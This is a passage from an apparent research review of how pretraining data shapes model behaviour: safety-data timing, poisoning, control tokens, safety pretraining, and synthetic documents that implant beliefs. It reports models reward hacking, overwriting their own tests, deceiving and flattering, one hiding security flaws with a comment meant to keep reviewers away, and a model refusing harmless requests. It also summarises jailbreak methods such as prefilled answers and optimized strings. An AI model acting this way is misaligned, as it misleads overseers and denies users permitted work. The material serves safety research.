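The same documents can have different effects depending on when they enter training. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They used three kinds of safety data: harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and harmful text with a warning tag. One model received this data from the start. Two others started with text that had passed a safety filter and received the safety data later, one after 20 percent of the tokens and the other after 60 percent. A fourth trained only on the filtered text.

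Sam and colleagues conclude that starting earlier generally makes models more robust, but in their detailed results the best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20 or 60 percent often produced the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on math problems, which can weaken safety training, starting at about 20 percent worked best. The model that saw only filtered text was the least safe of the base models.

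Starting at 0 percent usually worked best with a search method that uses the warning tag. This method develops ten candidate answers in parallel and repeatedly drops the half to which the model assigns the highest probability of leading to the tag. It only works if the model has learned which text the tag goes with, so the extra training from an early start probably helped. But later starts did better against prompts optimized to break the model's safeguards, even with this method.

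The experiment doesn't isolate timing, because a model that started earlier also saw more safety data. The training mixture included safety data for 600 billion tokens in one run, 480 billion in another and 240 billion in the third. With ordinary sampling, the models with less exposure often did better, so the amount of exposure alone can't explain their safety. Training on ordinary text first may have helped, but the researchers did not test that with equal amounts of safety data.

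In their midtraining experiments, Liu and colleagues separately varied when they added computer code to the training data and what share of the data it made up. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on 128 billion tokens, adding code at points between 12 billion and 105 billion tokens into training. From then on, code made up 10 to 80 percent of the mixture. An 80 percent share gave the lowest loss on code when the code was added early, but was much worse than a 10 percent share when it was added at 105 billion tokens.

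A higher share did not make up for a late start. The loss rose from the first of these schedules to the last, even though the later ones contained more code (the totals follow from the start and the share):

| Start of code data | Share of code from then on | Total code tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 42 billion tokens | 10 percent | about 9 billion |
| 63 billion tokens | 20 percent | about 13 billion |
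| 84 billion tokens | 30 percent | about 13 billion |

Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less able to adapt to a high share of new material late in training. They compared 20 percent code from an early point with pure code from 83 billion tokens onwards. After fine-tuning on Python, the larger model's loss on Python was 2.134 with the early mixture and 2.219 with pure code. With the early mixture, the model also forgot less of its ordinary web text, even though that mixture contained only about half as much code in total.

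In *Hubble* and *Just Go Parallel*, the material stopped early and models lost what they had learned, whereas Liu and colleagues kept adding code until the end. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between the results. An early start may help a model build a broad ability as long as the examples continue. For a narrow target in a small number of documents, the last exposures may matter more. A disposition might need both an early start and late exposures, but none of these experiments measured a disposition with a fixed number of documents.

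### What repetition and inserted text cost

If a fixed number of documents is enough, their share of the data falls as corpora grow, and their side effects should shrink. If the documents must instead make up a fixed share, the developer can't avoid the side effects by training on more text. In one set of runs with a 410-million-parameter model, Gu and colleagues raised the share of biographies to 30 percent. Average accuracy on five general tests fell by about 2 percentage points, and the model still recalled almost none of the biographies.

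Repeating a small set of documents can also reduce a model's overall performance. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, 90 percent of them unique and the rest copies of a small subset. When that subset was 0.1 percent of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

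Repeating a larger subset a few times did much less harm, and so did repeating a tiny one very many times. The researchers suspect that the damage peaks in between because the model can only just memorize the subset, and doing so takes up much of its capacity. The ability to copy text from the prompt was harmed most. When repeated data made up 3 percent of the training data and was repeated the most harmful number of times, some models copied a passage only as well as models a third their size, although their overall loss was nearly unaffected.

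Hernandez and colleagues reported this damage at much larger shares of the corpus than a developer's documents would usually make up. For example, a thousand documents of 1,000 tokens, repeated 100 times, come to 0.01 percent of a trillion tokens.

Fewer repeats were enough to harm larger models. From this trend, Hernandez and colleagues predicted that even two passes could noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters trained on only 100 billion tokens. Newer results by Chai and Xiong suggest that the amount of distinct text is crucial. They trained models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters on repeated passes over whole corpora. When the amount of distinct text grew with the model, about four passes over web text gave the lowest loss at every size. When the amount was fixed, the best number of passes for a model 16 times as large was a quarter as high. Neither experiment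 shows how many times a small set of documents can safely be repeated inside a huge corpus, but both suggest that developers should write more distinct documents for larger models instead of repeating the old ones more often.

The content of inserted text can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this for random characters and for unexpected switches into French. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and compared their perplexity on ordinary text with that of models trained without the inserted text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power of the share ε of corrupted tokens:

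Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Surprisingly, the exponent *a* was not a whole number. The loss is almost flat near the best parameter settings, so if a small share of bad text moves the parameters in proportion to ε, the loss should rise in proportion to ε², and *a* should be 2. Halder and colleagues prove this for smooth losses and propose that rare but informative examples cause the difference in real language data. The proof is sound under its assumptions, but the explanation for language models is still a hypothesis.

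The exponent *a* determines how quickly the harm shrinks as the share falls. Reducing the share by a factor of 100 divides the harm by 10,000 if *a* is 2, by 1,000 if it is 1.5 and by only 100 if it is 1. According to the theory, the exponent in large models should start near 1 and rise during training. In the experiments, both *a* and *C* changed with model size and training time, so a developer can't directly use the harm measured in a small model as an estimate for a large one.

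Well-written documents about an honest assistant should do less harm than random characters. If the power law continues to very low shares, a small set of either would do very little harm. At one millionth of the data, even an exponent of 1 would make the increase in perplexity 10,000 times smaller than at 1 percent.

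## Labelling the pretraining data as good or bad

A developer can also leave the corpus almost unchanged and label its text as good or bad, using markers that researchers call control tokens. If the marker for bad text precedes every insult in the training data, the model still learns what insults look like, but it learns to expect them after that marker. The developer can then prompt the model with the marker for good text.

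### Pretraining with human feedback

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on three kinds of unwanted output: toxic language, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. For each kind, they trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, which is very small by current standards.

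They split the documents into segments, which were sentences in prose and lines in code, and used software to score each one. For toxicity, the score was a classifier's estimated probability that the sentence was toxic. For the other two tasks, it was the number of detected violations per character. They call the approach pretraining with human feedback, although no person read the segments.

They compared five ways of using the scores with ordinary pretraining:

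| Method | Treatment of bad segments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Puts a marker for bad text before them, and a marker for good text before the others | Least unwanted output on two tasks, second on code style |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a bad average score and repeats the rest to fill the token budget | Best on code style, but the largest loss of capability on code and personal information |
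| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of each of their tokens | Large reduction in toxicity, small reductions on the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives them less weight in the loss | Small reductions, clear loss of capability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights text by how far its score exceeds the score that the model expected | Small reductions, clear loss of capability |

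### One sentence from scoring to generation

Let x₁ to xₙ be the segments of a document and c₁ to cₙ their markers. Ordinary pretraining maximizes log p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Conditional training maximizes

log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

and changes nothing else. The model predicts the markers in the same way as it predicts words.

Suppose a news comment reads: "The council met on Tuesday. Only a moron would trust the mayor." The classifier gives the first sentence a toxicity of 0.0002 and the second 0.95 (invented figures). The threshold in the toxicity experiment was very strict, at 0.00056, so the first sentence gets the good marker and the second the bad one. The objective for this comment is the sum of four terms:

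log p(c₁) + log p(x₁ | c₁) + log p(c₂ | c₁, x₁) + log p(x₂ | c₁, x₁, c₂)

The third term trains the model to predict from the context that a toxic sentence is coming. The fourth trains it to write the insult, but only after the bad marker. To generate text, the researchers started with the good marker. For toxicity and personal information, they also set the probability of both markers to zero from then on. The model then continued with the kind of sentence that had followed the good marker in training.

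The good marker is therefore a cue in the sense used for backdoors. The sentences with the bad marker are the contrasting examples, and they closely match the good sentences because they often come from the same document.

### Less unwanted text at little cost

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the classifier used in training. The average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. It was still falling when training ended. Reusing the classifier favors the method somewhat, since the model could have learned the classifier's mistakes.

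They also had another model search for prompts that would make the models produce the unwanted text. On toxicity and personal information, conditional training kept the scores up to ten times lower than ordinary pretraining did. But the scores rose with each of the ten rounds of search and had not begun to level off by the last.

Conditional training hardly affected most measures of capability. The models were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning on eight language tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 points against 72.1 for the ordinary model, and the personal-information model averaged 72.5. The exception was writing working code, where all the feedback methods did worse than ordinary pretraining on at least one measure, and filtering lost the least.

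### Feedback only late in training

Developers usually apply feedback after pretraining. To imitate this, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models after 50 or 90 percent of the tokens and used the markers only for the rest. For personal information, this gave:

| Part of training with markers | Tokens with markers | Detected items per character of output |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
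| Last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth | about 330 million | 0.0023 |

The model trained with markers throughout produced one item of personal information per 770 characters, compared with one per 430 when markers appeared only in the last tenth of training. Models that saw markers only late in training were also much easier to attack. Prompts from one round of search worked as well on them as prompts from ten rounds did on the model with markers throughout.

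Korbak and colleagues conclude that learning the wanted behavior from the start is better than learning the unwanted behavior first and then unlearning it. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the models that started late also saw fewer labeled tokens. Adding two new markers to a partly trained model also set it back for about 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shortest run. Sam and colleagues varied when several safety measures began and found that starting earlier is not always better.

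We can also use the table to estimate how much labeling is needed. When the labeled text was cut to a tenth, the model produced less than twice as much personal information, so the benefit shrank far more slowly than the amount of labeling. But that tenth was still 330 million tokens, which is a lot for a model trained on only ten times as much text in total.

### Labels on part of the data

Korbak and colleagues labelled about 99 percent of the sentences and left the rest unlabelled because doing so slightly improved the model's general ability. This is far more than a few examples, but later work suggests that developers can label much less.

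Google used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2, its 2023 language model. Korbak and colleagues report that Google got good results with these tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus, notes that Google's report gives too little detail about the method. PaLM 2 is evidence that partial labeling can work at the scale of a commercial model, but it doesn't help developers decide how much to label.

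In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on samples of 2,000 tokens, which they had scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. Only 4.14 percent of the samples scored 0.5 or more. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before 90 percent of these, and a corresponding sentence before 90 percent of the samples that scored below 0.1. This labelled 3.7 percent of the data as toxic and 31 percent as non-toxic, and left 65 percent unchanged.

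They tested the models on about 100,000 sentence openings, with 25 continuations each, and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. When the prompt began with the non-toxic label, this happened 61 percent less often than with an ordinary model. Replacing the toxic samples with non-toxic ones reduced the rate by only 17 percent. A second version, which used a line such as "toxicity: 0.1" instead of a sentence as the label and labeled only 21 percent of the data, also reduced toxicity, but by less.

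Most of the benefit depended on the label being in the prompt. Without it, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, so the model did little better than an ordinary one. The labels had taught the model to write non-toxic text on request rather than by default. A developer can add the label to every prompt, but anyone who controls the whole prompt can remove it.

The share of toxic labels was small, but the shorter training runs used 96 million samples, so about 3.6 million of them carried a toxic label and 30 million a non-toxic one. Neither Korbak and colleagues nor Prabhumoye and colleagues looked for the smallest number of labels that works. They had little reason to, because a classifier can label millions of texts with little effort.

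### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with other changes to the data. They had GPT-4 score 10,000 web texts for safety and used the results to train a classifier that helped score a corpus of 600 billion tokens from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Only a small number of texts therefore needed a GPT-4 score, even though the model was trained on an enormous number.

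They kept the safest text unchanged. A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. It turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. It then turned those dialogues into articles that teach the same moral. The rewritten lessons and conversations alone came to more than 100 billion tokens.

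Finally, they inserted a warning marker at random positions in the unsafe text only. The markers made up 5 percent of each unsafe passage's length, or about 100 markers in 2,000 tokens. For generation, they developed the search method that Sam and colleagues later used, which steers the output away from the marker.

To measure the contribution of each step, the researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned them on math problems to see whether it lasted. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests:

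| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 percent |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8 percent |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6 percent |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 percent |
| The same, plus moral articles | 20.0 percent |
| The same, plus tags and the search method | about 8 percent |

Maini and colleagues say the moral articles brought the largest gain, but in their figures the articles lowered the rate by 5 points, the refusals by 8.5 and the rewritten text by 10. Each model also included everything from the earlier steps, so the order of the steps could affect these differences. The last row changes both the data and the way the model generates text, so its result can't be attributed to the tags alone.

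Before the math fine-tuning, models with and without the safety data almost never complied with harmful requests. A developer who had stopped testing after post-training would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference. Using the tags in pretraining also worked much better than using them only in fine-tuning, which gave a compliance rate of about 30 percent after the math fine-tuning.

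General ability barely changed. The average over nine standard tests was 42.8 percent with raw text and 42.9 percent with the rewritten text, refusals and articles. Maini and colleagues also found no increase in refusals of harmless requests. But Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, later tested the released model and found that it did refuse harmless requests, such as one to write an advertisement for diapers. They compared it with a model of the same size that had different post-training, so the pretraining data may not be the cause of these refusals.

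### A judgment after every passage

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes a method called Safety Reflection Pretraining. The researchers split each document into passages of up to 100 words and inserted a short verdict from a safety classifier after each one. The verdict was either "safe" or "unsafe", and unsafe verdicts also named the kind of harm. The researchers ended the document after an unsafe verdict so that the model would learn to stop there.

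A marker before a passage guides what the model writes next, whereas a verdict after the passage trains it to assess what it has just written. Li, Tang and colleagues hoped that training on verdicts would let the model recognise a harmful answer while still writing it. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. At one verdict per 100 words, or about 130 tokens, that makes at least 700 million verdicts, nearly all of them presumably "safe".

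They also added verdicts to the example answers used in post-training. To find out which stage mattered, they trained models with verdicts in one stage, in both or in neither. They then attacked the models in two ways: by starting the model's answer with the first 20 characters of a harmful one, and by adding a string of words optimized to prevent a refusal. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests with which the models complied:

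| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Answer started for the model | Optimized string (AdvBench requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2 | 35.7 |
| Yes | No | 65.5 | 60.2 |
| No | Yes | 17.7 | 7.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5 | 1.6 |

Hundreds of millions of verdicts in pretraining gave the model no protection after post-training that contained no verdicts. Before post-training, the model with verdicts completed harmful text in 2.9 percent of cases, compared with 9.9 percent for the ordinary model. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference between the pretraining and post-training data. Post-training showed the model many answers without verdicts, and it apparently learned to answer that way.

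Verdicts in post-training were responsible for most of the improvement, which suggests that pretraining documents alone may not be enough to instill a behavior. Adding verdicts in pretraining cut the remaining failures by more than half. The model with both also recognized 91 percent of unsafe answers, compared with 80 percent for the model with verdicts only in post-training. General ability was about the same as without verdicts.

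The combined method resisted later fine-tuning only when the researchers mixed about 30 of their own post-training examples into the attacker's data and made every answer begin with a verdict. With these measures, the model complied with 7 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful answers, compared with 79.5 percent without them. A developer can take these precautions while it controls the model, but can't enforce them after releasing the weights.

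#### Fewer verdicts

The researchers also varied the spacing of the verdicts in a model with 360 million parameters, trained on 25 billion tokens. When they wrote the start of the model's answer, it complied with 21 percent of harmful requests if verdicts came every 100 words, 27 percent at 200 words, 39 percent at 300 and 33 percent at 1,000. The difference between 100 and 200 words was much larger when they attacked the model with optimized strings, with compliance on the AdvBench requests rising from 0.7 to 22 percent.

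The spacing changed in post-training as well as in pretraining, so a model with verdicts every 1,000 words had also learned to check its answers that rarely. It would finish many harmful answers before the first check. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model needs a very large number of labels, or how many verdicts pretraining needs when post-training has them every 100 words.

Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need verdicts only in a later part of the corpus, but they did not test this. In their experiments, models with up to 4 billion parameters still benefited from verdicts in pretraining, but larger models learned to classify harmful text much better from post-training alone.

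### Why not remove the bad text?

Filtering is simpler than labelling because it needs no markers, special prompts or matching changes in post-training. The model also can't learn anything from text it never sees. In Korbak and colleagues' comparison, filtering was the best or second-best method on every task.

One drawback of filtering out toxic text is that a strict filter also removes many harmless documents. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that 85 percent of the documents in a large web corpus remained under the mildest of three toxicity limits, 57 percent under the next and 22 percent under the strictest.

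Models can also work out harmful answers from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this in an invented world of drugs and effects, where the only harmful act is saying which drug causes a given injury. They removed every such statement from the training data but kept statements about what each drug does. After post-training, models with 135 million parameters refused harmful questions. But after fine-tuning on harmless questions, they correctly answered 43 percent of the harmful ones, because they had learned to reverse the remaining statements. Removing every mention of an injury nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73 to 54 percent. Adding verdicts to the first filtered set reduced harmful answers to 2 percent and left accuracy on safe questions at 75 percent.

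The reversal is unusually easy in the invented world because it contains little besides drugs and effects. There is some evidence of a similar effect with real data, since compliance rose when Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest text, though by only 5 points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports no obvious need to filter the rest of the corpus when it includes documents about well-behaved AI.

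#### Models that have seen bad text

Bad text may even make a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, in amounts from 0 to 25 percent. They then reduced toxicity by steering, or shifting the model's internal activations away from the direction that represents toxicity as it generates text.

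Steering works badly when that direction also represents other things. Li, Chen and colleagues measure this overlap, which they call entanglement, with directions of length 1:

entanglement of feature i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them or its opposite. In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data had higher entanglement than the others. Its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of it. They reasoned that a model trained on clean text might similarly have no separate representation of toxicity.

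The language model results fit this account. With 4chan posts in the pretraining data, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the activations about one percentage point more accurately on average, and a few parts of the model became especially good at separating toxic from non-toxic text. Without steering, the models became more toxic with each addition of 4chan text. With strong steering, toxicity first fell and then rose as the share of 4chan text grew.

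These posts had no labels, so the experiment supports keeping bad text in pretraining but doesn't show that labelling it helps. The researchers used labels only after pretraining, when they fitted the classifiers to about 7,200 texts that people had rated. This suggests a method that needs less labelling, in which the model sees unlabelled examples in pretraining and researchers then use a few thousand labels to identify what those examples have in common. Korbak and colleagues' results are better evidence for labels in pretraining, since their ordinary and conditional models trained on the same corpus and differed only in the markers.

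### Labeling a behavior that is rare

Toxic sentences are common on the web, and a classifier can recognize most of them in isolation, but a rare behavior is harder to label. If the corpus contains almost no stories in which an AI reports its own mistakes, the developer has almost nothing to mark as good and still has to write the documents about Alder.

Labels could help more with the opposite behavior. A corpus may contain many stories in which an AI hides an error, and labelling them as bad would keep them in the data as a contrast to the new documents. But the classifier would need the whole story as context, because a sentence such as "All tests passed" is harmless unless an earlier paragraph shows that a test failed. Scoring single sentences worked for insults and phone numbers, but it would miss a hidden error like this.

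## From reading about a behavior to showing it

Documents about Alder can describe its honesty without containing an example of it. An encyclopedia entry might state that Alder reports its own mistakes, and a news story might quote an engineer who relies on this. A developer who trains a model on such text hopes the model will later report a mistake of its own, in a conversation that mentions neither Alder nor the rule. This would be out-of-context learning, in which a model shows a behavior that its training data only describes and the prompt doesn't mention.

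Most researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term when a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning doesn't appear in its context. The model may have done the reasoning in its internal computation or during training.

A model can know a description, believe it or act on it. It knows the description if it can say what Alder does when asked. It believes the description if it also sticks to it when someone disagrees and reasons from it, for example when estimating how many error reports a company that uses Alder should expect. It acts on the description if it reports its own error while working on another task.

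To act on the description, the model also has to apply it to itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) compares this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He knows the fact, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

### A chatbot that answers in German

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots with different tasks. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with that country's calling code. The researchers fine-tuned base models on descriptions of these chatbots, without any sample answers. They then gave each model a question and the name of a chatbot, and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

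Repeating one sentence per chatbot did not work. After training on 300 copies of each sentence, GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model far behind current ones, got at most 6 percent of the answers right. It had scored 2 percent before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 different wordings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17 percent. Varied wording therefore mattered more than the number of exposures, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies.

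In some runs, the researchers added three more chatbots with descriptions and sample answers, so that the model could learn that a description predicts behavior. This improved accuracy on the original seven, but only if the descriptions included paraphrases. Paraphrasing a tenth of the descriptions was enough to raise accuracy clearly above the untrained model's.

Larger models acted on the descriptions more often and needed fewer of them. Given enough data, the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as the largest, but they improved much less at acting on them. Small models also do the tasks worse when the prompt contains the description, so part of this gap is unrelated to out-of-context learning.

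Combining information from two documents was harder. When the prompt named only the company that makes the chatbot, the model had to recall that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best model got 9 percent right across all the tasks, although some GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one prompt. An assistant trained on documents about Alder similarly has to connect itself to Alder and Alder to the policy.

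Descriptions can also influence later training. Berglund and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on the descriptions. The model wrote movie reviews as Pangolin and earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, though the prompt did not mention German. After 500 steps, it wrote 88 percent of its reviews in German. Models trained without the descriptions of Pangolin never discovered the larger reward. The descriptions made the model likely enough to try German that reinforcement learning could strengthen the behavior. Afterwards, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

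### Building a fictional world from documents

Three hundred rewordings of a sentence look nothing like the web, where a fact turns up in recipes, lawsuits and forum arguments. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe a way to produce more natural variety. The method, synthetic document fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. The researchers write a detailed description of a fictional world in which a claim is true. In one such world, gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.
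2. From this description, they derive a list of key facts.
3. A language model expands each key fact into types of document, then ideas, then finished documents, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.
4. It then criticizes and rewrites every document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the fictional world.
5. The researchers train the target model on the documents as if they were pretraining text.

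The revision step at first seemed to have a large effect. In June 2025, the researchers reported that a bug had exaggerated this effect. The model that wrote the first drafts had never received the description of the fictional world, so some drafts contradicted the description. After the researchers fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents per claim (range 10,000 to 80,000). More documents strengthened the belief in every model they tried. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, more passes through the same documents also helped, as did updating all of its parameters instead of a small added set. Later projects adopted similar numbers, such as *AuditBench* (2026), which uses 40,000 documents for each behavior it implants. These numbers are conventions that work, and fewer documents might be enough.

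The documents can be synthetic. When Wang and colleagues taught models about recent news, synthetic documents worked about as well as real articles with the same number of tokens.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues examined whether models trained this way believe the claims or merely repeat them. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training. Each time, they used 40,000 synthetic documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims fell into four groups:

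| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before they end | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

To test how far a belief spread, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on it indirectly. A model trained on text saying that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate what a bakery spends on maintenance. The models used the false claims consistently in such tasks, except for some that were blatantly false.

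The researchers then tried to talk the models out of their beliefs. They told the models that their recent training contained something false and that they should rely on common sense, asked them to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Most beliefs survived all of this, though the blatantly false ones often did not. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Claims that appeared only in the prompt held up much worse. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also found that even models trained to accept claims from the prompt gave way to push-back more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about one claim.

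In a further test on a smaller model, the researchers found a single direction in its internal activations that separated most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but it missed all the claims about events after the training data end and three of the five about earlier events. A claim's plausibility before training also predicted how well it would take hold. On most tests, the probability that the untrained model assigned to the false answers explained about 60 percent of the variation.

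#### Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With 10,000, models answered direct questions in line with the more plausible claims, but adding more documents still improved results for blatantly false claims and on harder tests. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so 10,000 of them total 5 million tokens, or one part in 200,000 of a trillion-token corpus. But synthetic documents made up half of the text in this experiment, so it is only weak evidence of how many documents pretraining would need.

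For plausible claims, a smaller set of documents repeated more often worked about as well for the same amount of training. It worked less well for harder claims, such as that reviewers ignore any code that follows a certain comment. Belief in that claim was 80 percent with 40,000 distinct documents and 50 percent with 2,000.

The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them, down to a single prompt that only asked for rewordings of the fictional world's description. Variety made little difference on direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at indirect questions, which required applying the belief elsewhere. A developer who checks only whether the model can describe Alder would underestimate the value of variety.

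The documents also worked better when they were consistent with each other and stated the claim clearly. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or absent.

#### Acting on a fact and adopting a habit

These experiments tested knowledge and belief thoroughly, but action in only one limited sense. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F puts that temperature in a recipe because its task is to write one that works, but believing that Alder reports its errors gives a model no comparable reason to report its own. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they implanted isolated facts, and that many AI safety uses may need connected systems of beliefs or beliefs about values.

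Models can also act on a factual claim that they reject when asked to evaluate it. Models trained on the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but rejected it when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case with the claim about code comments. A model they had instructed to hide security flaws in code sometimes added the comment to keep reviewers away, but it almost always recognized the claim as false when shown the true and false accounts side by side.

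### Recall that does not change decisions

Models more often fail in the opposite way: they can repeat a claim but don't use it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on false information about capital cities and compared them with models trained on matching true information. When asked directly, the models trained on false information gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In a card game that depended on the same knowledge, that training shifted their choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

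*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a set of notes from Apollo Research, describes the same problem in everyday use. The group usually trained on about 9,600 documents totaling 20.5 million tokens. Models answered questions about the documents well but often ignored them when working on a task. Making the documents resemble the task helped. For example, if the task is to revise a TypeScript program, a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming may have no effect, while one about how regulators want TypeScript programs to handle errors may work. For the same total number of tokens, three passes through a smaller set of documents often changed behavior more than one pass through a larger set.

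If documents work best when they resemble the test, a developer who wants honesty to be a general disposition in Alder needs documents for every kind of situation where it should be honest, and the model may still not extend the behavior to situations nobody anticipated. The notes suggest that larger models may not need documents that match the test as closely.

### Documents about reward hacking

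In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic directly tested whether reading about a behavior changes how a model acts. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that a broken program passes. The researchers trained base models on one of two sets of synthetic documents. One set claimed that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, always hacks when it can, and the other claimed that it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.

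The researchers gave the models office and writing tasks that tempted them to cheat, and used another model to judge both the answers and the private notes that the models wrote beforehand. The table shows the percentage of responses with reward hacking and the percentage with reasoning about how to maximize reward:

| Model and training documents | Reward hacking | Reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|
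| Largest model, no documents | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Largest model, "Claude always hacks" | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Largest model, "Claude never hacks" | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, no documents | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Haiku, "Claude always hacks" | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Haiku, "Claude never hacks" | 2.9 | 0.3 |

Descriptions alone thus changed the models' behavior in both directions. The effect was modest, and one of the larger models did not hack more after reading that Claude always does. Both sets of text were large, with 92 million tokens in the honest set and 150 million in the other, and each was used three times. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. Some was visible at the first measurement, after about 14 million tokens, which is close to the 20 million that Slocum and colleagues used for a single fact.

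#### What remained after post-training

Hu and colleagues then continued training the Haiku models. In the mildest version, reinforcement learning taught only the answer format. The model trained on documents about a hacking Claude remained more deceptive and more inclined to flatter users. It also tried to overwrite the tests for its own code in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for the model trained without those documents.

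More realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst behavior. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to about zero, and deception returned to normal except for a small rise in deceptive reasoning under one method. Subtler effects sometimes lasted. Models that had read about an honest Claude still hacked less after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, but fine-tuning on example conversations erased the difference. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning preserves more of these effects because the model learns from its own answers rather than from answers supplied by others. They tested each method separately and expect that using both in sequence, as developers do, would leave even less of the effects.

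As with Pangolin, the documents could influence what a model learned later, even after their visible effect was gone. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models until they showed very little reasoning about reward, then rewarded them for hacking. All of them hacked more, but those that had been trained on documents about a Claude that hacks reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

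### A stated belief that later training ignores

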